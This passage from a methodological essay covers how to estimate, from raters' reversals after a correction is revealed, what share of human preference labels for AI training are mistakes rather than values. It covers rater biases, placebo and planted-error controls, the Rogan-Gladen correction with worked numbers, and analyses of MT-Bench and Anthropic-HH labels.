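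Labels with no preference behind them are a problem for anyone who sorts labels into mistakes and values, even without a reliable estimate of how many there are. Suppose 100 raters choose between two equally good replies to "Hello" and don't care which they get. If they choose again after a reveal that gives them no reason to care, about 50 will switch. A researcher who counts switches as mistakes and kept choices as values will report about 50 of each, though the labels reflect neither. Asking the raters again without any new information would also produce about 50 switches, so the researcher could see that the reveal had no effect.

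Sometimes the reveal gives raters a preference they didn't have before. A rater who thought the painkiller answers were equally good and clicked A at random now has a reason to choose B. The label for A is still a rater mistake as defined earlier, because the rater would withdraw it on learning the fact. But the rater never preferred A, so it would be wrong to conclude that they chose it for its fluent writing.

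A rater can also answer consistently without having a preference. Wu recalls an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A rater with a similar habit would look perfectly consistent in a retest that kept both answers in the same positions. If the retest shuffled the positions, the rater's choices would look inconsistent.

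Checking for all this costs fairly little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, 500 repeats add $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to notice someone who clicks at random but not to measure a person's consistency precisely, because an estimate from 20 repeats can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

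### Trusting the note or pleasing the researcher

Some raters will switch because the correction comes from pharmacists, without considering whether the error matters to them. This deference can be reasonable, since most people can't check a maximum dose themselves, and someone who wants to prevent an overdose is right to trust the leaflet. But a deferential rater might also switch after a wrong or trivial note, so a researcher who sees only the switch can't tell whether the fact mattered to the rater.

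Other raters may doubt the note or not care about it, but switch because they think the researcher wants them to. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what a researcher hopes for. A reveal study has plenty of these, since pointing out an error and then asking for the choice again makes the study's purpose fairly obvious. Paid raters may also worry that they will lose future work if they don't switch.

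It's hard to say how large these effects are in preference labelling. The closest measurement comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiments with lotteries, where people changed their choices to satisfy deliberately unappealing control axioms in 20 percent of conflicts. The effect may be smaller in labelling, because some of those people may have found the rule attractive, and few raters find an overdose hard to understand. Still, the figure suggests that a message on the screen can lead a noticeable share of people to change their choices without giving them a good reason.

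A placebo reveal, such as the note about a brand name, estimates this share directly. If raters who see it switch more often than raters who see no note, receiving a note must have an effect of its own. But the placebo probably underestimates deference, because a remark about brand names is less urgent than a warning about an overdose.

### Judging an answer by how things turned out

If raters are shown an outcome, they may give it too much weight. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four outcomes without knowing the result. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but the sentence was false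 for three of them.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no outcome | Estimate by students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each group had only 20 students, but Fischhoff found an increase in all 24 comparisons across four events, with an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome also affected which details seemed important. In another group, students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the officers having learned caution from their defeats than did students who read that the Gurkhas had won (5.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would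 have known.

Some of the increase may be reasonable, since people learn something about the two armies from who won the war. Fischhoff acknowledges this but doubts that it explains the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication with 890 people in 2021 and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. The 2021 replication repeated Fischhoff's second experiment and found a medium-sized effect.

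Hindsight bias does little harm when raters are shown a fact that was true all along. Answer A gave double the safe dose whether or not the rater could have guessed it. The bias matters more when the outcome depended partly on luck. If raters learn that someone followed the correct advice in answer B and had a rare allergic reaction, they may come to think the reaction was likely and reject B for failing to prevent it.

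Raters may overreact to an outcome even when they know the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds in one version and kills the man in the other. Twenty students rated the quality of the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

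Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated the decision higher after the success in 44 percent of comparisons and higher after the failure in 9 percent. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. The original sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, supports the conclusion that outcomes affect how people rate decisions. Baron and Hershey suggest that when a patient dies in surgery, people pay more attention to the risk as a reason not to operate. Similarly, a rater who reads about one harmed patient may give far more weight to a missing warning.

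These biases probably explain little of the fall in ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping study. Whether the television had 8K resolution was already settled when the chatbot gave its advice, so the reveal exposed a false claim rather than bad luck. For medical or financial advice, where luck affects the outcome, researchers should state the odds or show the whole range of results.

They can also ask raters to judge the answer on what was known at the time. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first put its chance at 59 percent on average. When the researchers then asked them for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49 percent. This result is more encouraging than Fischhoff's second experiment, though participants may also have lowered their estimates because they thought the new instruction called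 for it.

### Keeping a choice because one has made it

Baron and Hershey's students also showed the opposite tendency. Each student rated both versions of every case and gave them the same rating in 46 percent of comparisons. Many explained that they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it whatever the outcome. That was sensible, since the outcome was irrelevant. But in a reveal study the new information matters, and a rater who repeats the first answer from memory hides a mistake. Raters who have defended a choice in writing may feel even more committed to it, because changing it means admitting that their reasons were bad.

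Raters may also keep A because their favourable impression of it remains after their reasons for it are gone. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard demonstrated this effect, called belief perseverance, in 1975. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenter gave them scores decided in advance. Even after the experimenter fully explained this, participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than those with low scores did. The effect mostly disappeared when the experimenter also described belief perseverance and how it might be affecting them.

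The comparison with raters isn't exact, because Ross and colleagues took away false evidence, whereas a reveal adds true evidence. But something similar could happen with the painkiller answers. The rater reads A, decides that an expert must have written it, and notices its good organisation and helpful tone. The correction removes one reason for trusting A, but the rater still likes its organisation and tone. The rater may then keep A without deciding that fluency matters more than safety.

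### What "I still stand by it" is worth

Participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment did not object to 91 percent of 200 swapped answers, which is a reason to doubt a rater's own endorsement of an answer. One participant, comparing answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", chose one about the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

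Not everyone was so thoroughly taken in. Wu had AI models sort the explanations by content and then checked the results.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted answer | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

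Participants therefore clearly defended the wrong answer in about a fifth of the trials. In another third, they seem to have remembered what they liked about their real choice without noticing, or without mentioning, that the page showed something else. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have noticed at the time and thought it simpler to carry on.

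Whatever the reason, when raters go along with choices they never made, their endorsements of the choices they did make are weak evidence. Suppose every rater endorses a real choice and 91 percent endorse a swapped one. An endorsement is only 1.1 times as likely after a real choice as after a swapped one, so it barely helps show which answer the rater preferred. This calculation is rough because it treats staying silent about a swap as equivalent to saying "I still stand by it". But researchers should be wary of treating that sentence, or a fluent explanation after it, as proof that the label expresses a value.

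The 91 percent doesn't predict how many raters would ignore a correction, because Wu gave participants no new facts about the answers and never asked them to choose again. The page displayed only one answer and asked for reasons, so participants could object only by challenging the task itself. Many of the pairs were also close. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56 percent of the time, and people can easily overlook the loss of an answer they barely preferred. A rater who missed such a swap could still react strongly to news of an overdose.

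Raters' memories are also unreliable evidence of what they first thought. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people who had learned the outcome remembered their earlier expectations as closer to it than they had been. However, the same participants rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, the reverse of the usual hindsight bias. Researchers should therefore use the recorded first choice rather than ask raters to recall it.

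Reasons are more useful if raters give them along with the label, as the annotators for Weber-Genzel and colleagues did. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses those annotations, describes the explanations as valuable because they capture the reasoning at the time rather than a later rationalisation. People can also misdescribe their reasons at the time, but the explanation is at least attached to the label it is meant to explain.

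### A control for each problem

The specimen protocol for 300 pairs already contains most of the comparisons that researchers need.

| Problem | Usual effect on reversals | Control | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency, including labels with no preference | Raises them | No-information repeat | Changes with and without the reveal |
| Deference and the wish to please | Raises them | Placebo reveal | Changes after the placebo and after no note |
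| Notes that unsettle raters whatever they contain | Raises them | True note that supports the first choice | Changes after a supporting note and after no note |
| Hindsight and outcome bias | Depends on the outcome | Good and bad outcomes shown to different raters, with the same stated odds | Changes after each outcome |
| Commitment and belief perseverance | Lowers them | Blind or delayed second choice, and a group informed before choosing | Final choices with and without an earlier choice |

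That protocol needs no extra judgments to test supporting notes, because every rater receives the same note about A's doubled dose, and it confirms the choice of those who first chose B. These raters should switch less often than raters who see no note. If they switch just as often, many of them are probably not reading the notes. If they switch more often, the notes are making people doubt themselves for no good reason, and some of the reversals from A to B will have the same cause.

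A delay before the second choice helps raters forget what they picked, but it also gives their preferences more time to drift. The raters who are shown the truth and those who choose again without new information therefore need the same delay. If researchers wait three days for the first group and only ten minutes for the second, they will attribute three days of drift to the correction.

Waiting also does little to reduce belief perseverance, because raters can keep a good impression of A after forgetting that they chose it. Raters in the group informed before choosing see the correction from the start, so they have no earlier impression to hold on to.

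## Calculating the share of mistaken labels from the reversal rate

Suppose researchers point out the flaw in 100 chosen answers, and raters reverse 30 of those choices. The number of mistaken choices could be higher or lower than 30, because raters sometimes keep mistaken choices and sometimes reverse choices that were not mistakes. Researchers can estimate the number if they know how often raters reverse mistaken choices and how often they reverse the others.

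### From reversals to mistakes

Call a label sound if the rater would keep it on knowing the facts. The calculation uses four quantities:

- m is the share of mistakes among the revealed labels.
- d is the chance that a rater reverses a mistake after the reveal.
- f is the chance that a rater reverses a sound label after the reveal.
- r is the reversal rate that the researchers observe.

Every reversal comes from either a mistake or a sound label, so

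r = md + (1 − m)f.

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = m(d − f), and therefore

m = (r − f) / (d − f).

Suppose r is 0.30, f is 0.10 and d is 0.80. Then m = 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. With 700 revealed labels, the numbers come out whole:

| | Reversed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound labels | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| All labels | 210 | 490 | 700 |

The researchers see only the bottom row. In this example, 24 percent of the reversed labels were sound, and 8 percent of the kept labels were mistaken. The researchers can use the formula to estimate how many labels are mistaken, but not to tell which ones.

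Researchers estimate f from placebo reveals. If 10 percent of raters switch after the note about a brand name, they set f to 0.10. This method probably underestimates deference, so the true f may be higher. With f at 0.20, the same reversal rate gives an m of only 0.17. Placebo notes also go to raters whose labels are mistakes, so the method assumes that those raters switch after a placebo about as often as the others do.

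Measuring d, the share of mistaken labels that raters reverse after the reveal, requires labels known to be mistakes. Researchers can plant an error that nobody would defend, such as ten times the safe dose, in one of two answers that are otherwise equally long, clear and friendly, so that raters have no good reason to prefer the answer with the error. If 100 raters pick that answer and 80 of them reverse after the reveal, d is 0.80. The other 20 keep their choice even after learning of the error.

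Planted errors tend to be easier to understand than the errors AI systems make on their own. A rater grasps "ten times the safe dose" at once, but may not follow a correction about how two drugs interact. Planted errors would then give too high a value for d and too low a value for m. If d is 0.60 for the natural errors, m is 0.40 rather than 0.29.

### The same correction in medicine

Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Two properties of the test matter. Its sensitivity is the chance that an ill person tests positive, and its specificity is the chance that a healthy person tests negative. The correction is

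true share ill = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In a reveal study, a reversal corresponds to a positive test and a mistaken label to the illness. Sensitivity is d and specificity is 1 − f, so the formula again gives (r − f)/(d − f).

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the estimator to a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, less than half the raw figure, because even a low false positive rate can account for many of the positive results when most people are uninfected.

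The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero. Most of the uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the corrected estimate would have been about −1 percent, which is impossible. A reveal study with a very small placebo group can fail in the same way.

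The correction can also raise an estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade answers, and shows that the raw rate is too high when the true share is low and too low when the true share is high. With f at 0.10 and d at 0.80, the two errors cancel when a third of the labels are mistakes, which is why the raw rate of 30 percent in the worked example was close to the corrected 29 percent. The reversal rate would be 13.5 percent if 5 percent of the labels were mistakes, and 52 percent if 60 percent were.

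### Bounds when d is unknown

Many studies will have placebo reveals but no planted errors. They can still put limits on m. For a given r and f, m falls as d rises, and d can't exceed 1. Setting d to 1 therefore gives the lowest possible value:

m ≥ (r − f) / (1 − f) = 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22.

An upper bound needs a floor for d. If researchers can defend the claim that raters reverse at least half of their mistakes, then

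m ≤ (r − f) / (0.5 − f) = 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

So if d is between 0.5 and 1, 22 to 50 percent of the revealed labels are mistakes. This range is wide, but a developer who had assumed 5 percent would learn a lot from it.

A better way to justify the floor is to plant errors that are harder to understand than most natural ones, since easy ones probably make d look too high. If raters still reverse half of their mistakes on the harder errors, they probably reverse at least half of their mistakes on natural ones.

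Without evidence about d, the upper bound is useless. Edwards and colleagues point out that some combinations of sensitivity and specificity can't produce the observed rate. For example, if 30 percent of results are positive and specificity is above 0.7, sensitivity must be at least 0.3. Likewise, in a reveal study with r = 0.30 and f below 0.30, d must be at least 0.30. But if d is 0.30, the formula gives m = 1, meaning every revealed label would be a mistake.

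The lower bound depends on an accurate value of f. If f is 0.20, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.125. If f is 0.30, the bound is zero, because raters would then change their preference just as often even if they had made no mistakes.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose the study has 300 independent reveals and we treat d and f as known. The standard error of r is √(0.30 × 0.70/300), or about 0.026, so the 95 percent interval for r is 0.30 ± 0.052. Dividing by d − f widens the margin to ±0.074, so the interval for m runs from about 21 to 36 percent.

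Because the formula divides by d − f, the correction is imprecise when raters respond weakly to the truth. If d were 0.40, d − f would be 0.30, and the same 300 reveals would give an interval of plus or minus 17 points. If d and f were equal, raters would switch equally often whether or not they had made a mistake, so the number of switches would not depend on the number of mistakes, and the formula would divide by zero.

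In practice, researchers also have to estimate d and f. If n is the number of reveals, n_d the number of planted mistakes and n_f the number of placebo reveals, the approximate variance of m is

[ r(1 − r)/n + m²d(1 − d)/n_d + (1 − m)²f(1 − f)/n_f ] / (d − f)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the reversal rate, and the other two add the uncertainty in d and f. For the worked example with 300 reveals, this gives:

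| Evidence about d and f | 95 percent interval for m |
|---|---|
| Both known exactly | ±7 points |
| 100 planted mistakes and 200 placebo reveals | ±9 points |
| 30 planted mistakes and 30 placebo reveals | ±14 points |

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of about ten checked cases of each kind to decide how to divide the rest. The best split for the values in the worked example is nearly two placebo reveals for each planted mistake, because most labels are sound and an error in f therefore affects the estimate more. Planted mistakes will probably cost more, though, because researchers have to show them to many raters to find the ones who miss them.

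These intervals are too narrow if each rater contributes several labels. Some raters defer to every note and others ignore them all, so ten reveals to one person are less informative than one reveal each to ten people. A standard approximation is to multiply the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of labels per rater and ρ measures how similar one rater's responses are to each other. If 30 raters each receive ten reveals and ρ is 0.1, the variance nearly doubles. The 300 reveals provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the interval with d and f known widens from ±7 to ±10 points.

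Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by using a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments by different reviewers were similar, and corrected its counts with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Its bootstrap resampled whole papers 10,000 times instead of single pairs of comments, because comments on the same paper are related. A reveal study can likewise resample whole raters, keeping each rater's real and placebo reveals together. Since several raters also judge the same pair of answers, the pairs are worth resampling too.

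### When d and f vary

The formula works even if raters are more likely to reverse some mistakes than others, as long as d is the average chance of reversal over the mistakes in the study and f is the average over the sound labels. It gives a wrong result when researchers measure d on one mix of mistakes and apply it to another.

For example, suppose 30 percent of the revealed labels are mistakes, half about simple sums and half about drug interactions. Raters reverse 90 percent of the mistakes about sums and 50 percent of those about interactions, an average of 70 percent. With f at 0.10, the reversal rate is 28 percent. If the researchers planted only mistakes about sums, they will use a d of 0.90 and calculate an m of 22.5 percent. Their estimate will be a quarter too low, and a larger sample won't correct it.

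Comparisons between AI models are even more fragile. If raters make mistakes on 30 percent of the revealed labels for each of two models, but the second model argues for its errors so well that d is 0.60 instead of 0.80, the reversal rates will be 31 and 25 percent. A developer who uses 0.80 for both will wrongly conclude that the mistakes fell from 30 to 21 percent. The correction turns a six-point gap in reversal rates into a nine-point gap in estimated mistakes.

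Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when language models judged other models' answers to exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the gap corresponding to d − f was 0.38 on biology answers written by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on those written by Gemma 3. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both in biology, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In a simulation where the gap was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than making no correction.

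These judges were language models grading answers, so the numbers don't apply to human raters, but the arithmetic does. Human raters have at least as many reasons to respond differently to different errors. Researchers should estimate d and f separately for each model they compare, and check whether the values differ by topic, type of error and strength of the first preference. Fiedler recommends checking whether the interval for the difference between two groups includes zero. If it does, the groups may still differ, particularly if they are small.

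With small groups, the formula can again give impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct an AI judge's count of recommended items that a catalogue didn't contain. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately in an evaluation of language models, using 288 checked items to estimate the error rates. The interval for the difference between the conditions ran from −15 to +20 percentage points. A larger set of checked items would have narrowed it, but the researchers would still have had to assume that the error rates from those items applied to the items they were comparing.

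### From the revealed labels to the whole dataset

In the specimen protocol for 300 pairs, the main count covers only the labels that favour a flawed answer over a sound one. If m is 29 percent, that is the share of mistakes among those labels, not among all labels. To calculate the share among all labels, researchers also need to know how common labels that favour a flawed answer are in the original dataset. They have to check a random sample of that dataset, because they deliberately filled 80 percent of the protocol's pool with pairs that contain one flawed answer.

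Suppose experts can check half of the dataset, and 40 percent of the labels in that half favour the flawed answer. If 29 percent of those labels are mistakes, the mistakes detectable by a reveal make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about 6 percent of the dataset. The mistake rate in the checkable half is then about 12 percent, assuming the facts would not overturn any of its other labels.

Nobody has measured the other half. The total depends heavily on what one assumes about it.

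| Mistakes among the labels that experts can't check | Mistakes in the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| The same rate as in the checkable half (11%) | 11% |
| Twice that rate (23%) | 17% |
| All of them | 56% |

The first and last rows are unrealistic, but they are the only limits that the data impose without further assumptions.

The third row is quite plausible for difficult subjects. The pairs that experts can't settle often involve rare conditions, long programs or unresolved research questions, which are also hard for raters. The specimen protocol makes this worse by replacing any pair on which the two pharmacists disagree. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. In *CleanRM* (2026), each combination of prompt and answer has its own chance of being mislabeled,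 with separate chances for good answers marked bad and bad answers marked good. Both papers suggest that a mistake rate measured on easy questions is a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

Raters may make fewer mistakes on some uncheckable pairs, however. Two condolence letters contain few facts to get wrong, and a rater who prefers the warmer one would have little reason to change that preference. A dataset of mostly creative writing could therefore have a lower mistake rate overall than in its checkable part.

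Reweighting helps with part of the problem. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test, and they tended to be younger and more educated than the others. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused, which moved the corrected estimate from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. Researchers could similarly give more weight to revealed labels on long medical questions if the dataset contains many such questions. But reweighting can't help with kinds of questions that never appear among the revealed labels, so researchers would need to pay better experts to check at least a small random sample of those.

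### Lucky guesses

A rater who guesses between two answers will still pick the right one about half the time. Suppose raters guess on 40 percent of pairs and choose correctly on the rest. Half of the guesses are correct, so only 20 percent of the labels conflict with the truth. When raters are shown the truth, they have no reason to change the guesses that were correct.

Researchers can estimate how often raters guessed by doubling the share of labels that conflict with the truth, but only if the guesses split evenly between right and wrong. In this example, 20 percent of the labels conflict, so doubling gives the correct figure of 40 percent. If raters who guess choose the more fluent answer, and that answer is wrong 70 percent of the time, 28 percent of the labels conflict and doubling gives 56 percent instead of 40.

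The facts support the label in a lucky guess, so it is not a rater mistake as defined earlier, and a developer correcting the dataset can leave it alone. Lucky guesses do matter to a developer who wants to know whether raters can recognise a certain kind of error. Where raters guess evenly, half of the labels favour each answer, so a reward model fitted to them learns to score the right and wrong answers equally, and the raters will guess again on the next batch.

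Researchers can look for lucky guesses by asking raters to mark serious errors before they see any note. Someone who chose answer B but can't say what is wrong with A either guessed or preferred B for some other reason. Asking raters how confident they were would help separate these cases, though a confident rater can still be lucky.

### What MT-Bench implies about all its votes

In MT-Bench, raters saw an objection only when they disagreed with GPT-4, and they were willing to change their vote in 34 percent of those cases. Zheng and colleagues report agreement between GPT-4 and raters in two ways, so there are two estimates of the share of all votes this represents.

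| | Excluding ties | Including ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the rater agreed | 85% | 66% |
| They disagreed | 15% | 34% |
| Raters willing to change, as a share of disagreements | 34% | 34% |
| Raters willing to change, as a share of all votes | 5% | 12% |

The second column counts a disagreement when only the rater or only GPT-4 called a tie, and it treats GPT-4's contradictory verdicts as ties. Raters saw the notice when their choice differed from GPT-4's, which seems to include ties, so 12 percent may be more accurate. Both calculations assume that raters changed their choice equally often in every kind of disagreement. Zheng and colleagues don't break down the 34 percent, but a rater who called a tie is probably more willing to change than one with a firm preference.

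Treating either figure as the share of rater mistakes requires the stronger assumptions that every rater who gave way had made a mistake (f = 0) and that every rater who had made a mistake and saw an objection gave way (d = 1). Both are unlikely, but the first overstates the share of mistakes and the second understates it. With f at 0.10 and d at 0.80, m among the disagreements is 0.24/0.70, which is 34 percent again. With f at 0.20 and d still at 0.80, it falls to 23 percent, and the shares of all votes fall to about 3.5 and 8 percent. MT-Bench had no placebo objections or planted errors, so readers have to choose their own values for f and d.

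The calculation also leaves out any mistake that a rater shared with GPT-4, because raters who agreed with GPT-4 were shown no objection. Suppose each of them judges wrongly on 8 percent of pairs, independently of the other. They would disagree on about 15 percent of pairs, as they did in MT-Bench when ties are left out, and would both be wrong on less than 1 percent. Their errors probably overlap more than this, because the fluent working that misled GPT-4 in the mathematics examples can also mislead a person, and the calculation misses more mistakes as the overlap grows.

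Doctors face a similar problem when they order a confirming test only for patients who tested positive. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes this as the usual practice. The doctors learn which positives were false but not how many ill people tested negative. For MT-Bench, the remedy would have been to check a random sample of the votes that agreed with GPT-4 and reveal any errors to those raters too. Even 200 such votes would have shown whether shared mistakes were rare.

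### Estimates that never ask the rater again

Most estimates of wrong labels come from researchers who have no access to the raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain a prompt, the candidate answers and a label. Without a second choice made after the rater has seen the truth, researchers have to compare the labels with those of another judge.

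In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues scored the answers in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a committee of eight reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a test of reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label in 7.1 percent of cases, and one to three agreed in another 18.7 percent. Yeh and colleagues call these labels, about 26 percent of the dataset, unreliable. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites their work for the claim that the dataset contains "more than 25% of noise".

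That description is too strong, because the committee's disagreement can have several causes. Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each level of agreement and had three new annotators judge them. They then examined the pairs where no reward model supported the original label and most of the annotators also opposed it. They attributed 64 percent of these to clear mislabelling and the rest to subjective questions, different criteria, or two bad answers. Even if 64 percent of all labels without support were wrong, those errors would make up about 4.5 percent of the dataset. The sample was also so small that the 64 percent could easily be off by 15 points, and they give no comparable figure for the other labels.

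One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell from the text alone whether a label is mistaken. A user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The preferred answer suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected one recommends a bed and some toys. All eight reward models score the rejected answer higher, and most people would probably prefer it too. But the original rater may have enjoyed the joke, in which case learning more about dogs wouldn't change their preference.

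The committee can also miss real mistakes. If raters prefer a confident answer with the wrong dose, and the reward models also score it higher, the mistaken label gets full support. The committee's figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of rater mistakes.

Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that none of their reward models supported and removed some pairs in which both answers were likely to be bad. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 percent of comparisons with one trained on the original data. The result is useful to developers, but GPT-4o judged the comparisons and may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward models. The original raters might still have stood by many of the reversed labels.

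Different methods also give very different figures. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are unlikely given a model's predictions. It flagged 39 percent of the labels in the same Anthropic dataset, compared with 4 percent in HelpSteer and 48 percent in SHP, two other collections of human judgments. If 48 percent of the labels in a dataset were wrong, they would be hardly more accurate than coin flips. The SHP figure may reflect how badly the model predicts those labels as much as how often people made mistakes.

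In a few tasks, researchers can compare the labels with a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) did this for two sets of human judgments about a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and found that 60 percent of the labels in one set and 55 percent in the other contradicted the reward. Random choices would contradict it about half the time. People may have preferred movements that looked smooth or natural, while the reward formula measured something else. In that case, showing them the reward would not necessarily change their minds.

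Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, come closer to separating mistakes from values. They study labels for emotions and moral themes, where people can reasonably disagree. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept the reasoning behind it. To find unreasonable labels, they show a language model a text with its label and ask it to label the same text. If the model gives a different label despite having seen the original, they treat the original as suspect. This method avoids flagging many unusual opinions that a simple comparison would count as errors, but the language model still decides what is reasonable, without consulting the person who gave the label.

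These methods can help researchers choose which labels to reveal. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck any label that conflicts with every reward model on the committee. If an expert confirms the error and researchers then show it to the rater, the recheck becomes a reveal, and researchers can use its reversal rate in the formula. They would also need to reveal a random sample of the labels that the committee supported, to find mistakes that raters and reward models share.

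## Choices that raters keep after learning of the error

Some raters will read that Answer A recommends twice the safe dose, choose again and still pick A. They may care more about good writing than about safety, but a kept choice has at least four possible explanations, and only two of them are evidence about what the rater values. In 41 percent of disagreements in MT-Bench, raters found GPT-4's objection reasonable but kept their vote, and nobody asked them why.

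### Four readings and a question for each

A rater who still prefers A after reading the note about the error may value A's other qualities more than a correct dose, or may think the error too small to matter. Or the rater may not believe or understand the note, or may be defending a choice already made. A follow-up question can help check each explanation.

| Reading | Follow-up question | Answer that supports the reading | Evidence about values? |
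|---|---|---|---|
| Other qualities matter more | If B were as well written as A, which would you choose? | B, firmly | Yes |
| Disbelief or misunderstanding | What is the highest safe dose, and how sure are you? | A's figure, or serious doubt | No |
| Defence of an earlier choice | Which of these two new answers do you prefer? (The note is visible from the start.) | The accurate one | No |
| Error too small to matter | What could happen to someone who followed A? | Nothing serious | Yes, if the rater is right about the harm |

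The question about the dose should come first, since the other answers mean little if the rater still believes A's figure. To test whether the rater was only defending the old choice, the new pair needs a similar error and a similar gap in style. A rater who puts fluency first will pick the fluent, inaccurate answer again, but one who was only defending the old choice has no earlier choice to defend in the new pair. Several new pairs are better than one, because the rater may find the prose in any single pair less impressive.

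The question about harm can uncover another mistake. A rater may accept that A's figure is double the maximum dose but believe that doubling it is safe because maximums are set cautiously. The researchers should correct that belief and ask again before concluding that the rater doesn't mind overdoses.

Disbelief in the correction is probably common. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment in which German and English speakers read a chatbot's reply to a false statement and then rated the statement's accuracy. When the reply explicitly refuted the statement, only 44 percent of the German speakers' ratings and 47 percent of the English speakers' ratings were "somewhat inaccurate" or "very inaccurate". When the reply pushed back indirectly, both figures were about 29 percent. A note from two pharmacists should convince more people than a chatbot does, but even modest disbelief can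 account for most of the kept choices. Suppose 30 of 100 raters reject the note and keep A, while another 10 accept it and keep A for its prose. Three quarters of the kept choices then give no information about how the raters weigh safety against style.

### How bad the error has to be

Researchers can learn more by varying the size of the error. Let a be A's advantage in style, meaning how much more the rater would like A than B if both were correct. Let s be the severity of A's error, and w the weight the rater puts on each unit of severity. A rater who knows about the error keeps A as long as a is greater than w × s, and switches to B once the penalty w × s exceeds a. The flipping point is therefore

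s* = a / w, which gives w = a / s*.

The value of *a* is large for a rater who cares a lot about other qualities, and the penalty is small for a rater who thinks the error is trivial. Both raters are making the same comparison, so both readings of a kept choice are evidence about values.

Suppose the true maximum is eight tablets a day, and the researchers write five versions of A that differ only in the maximum they state. One rater scores the correct version five points above B and, although the researchers don't know this, deducts two points for every tablet over the limit.

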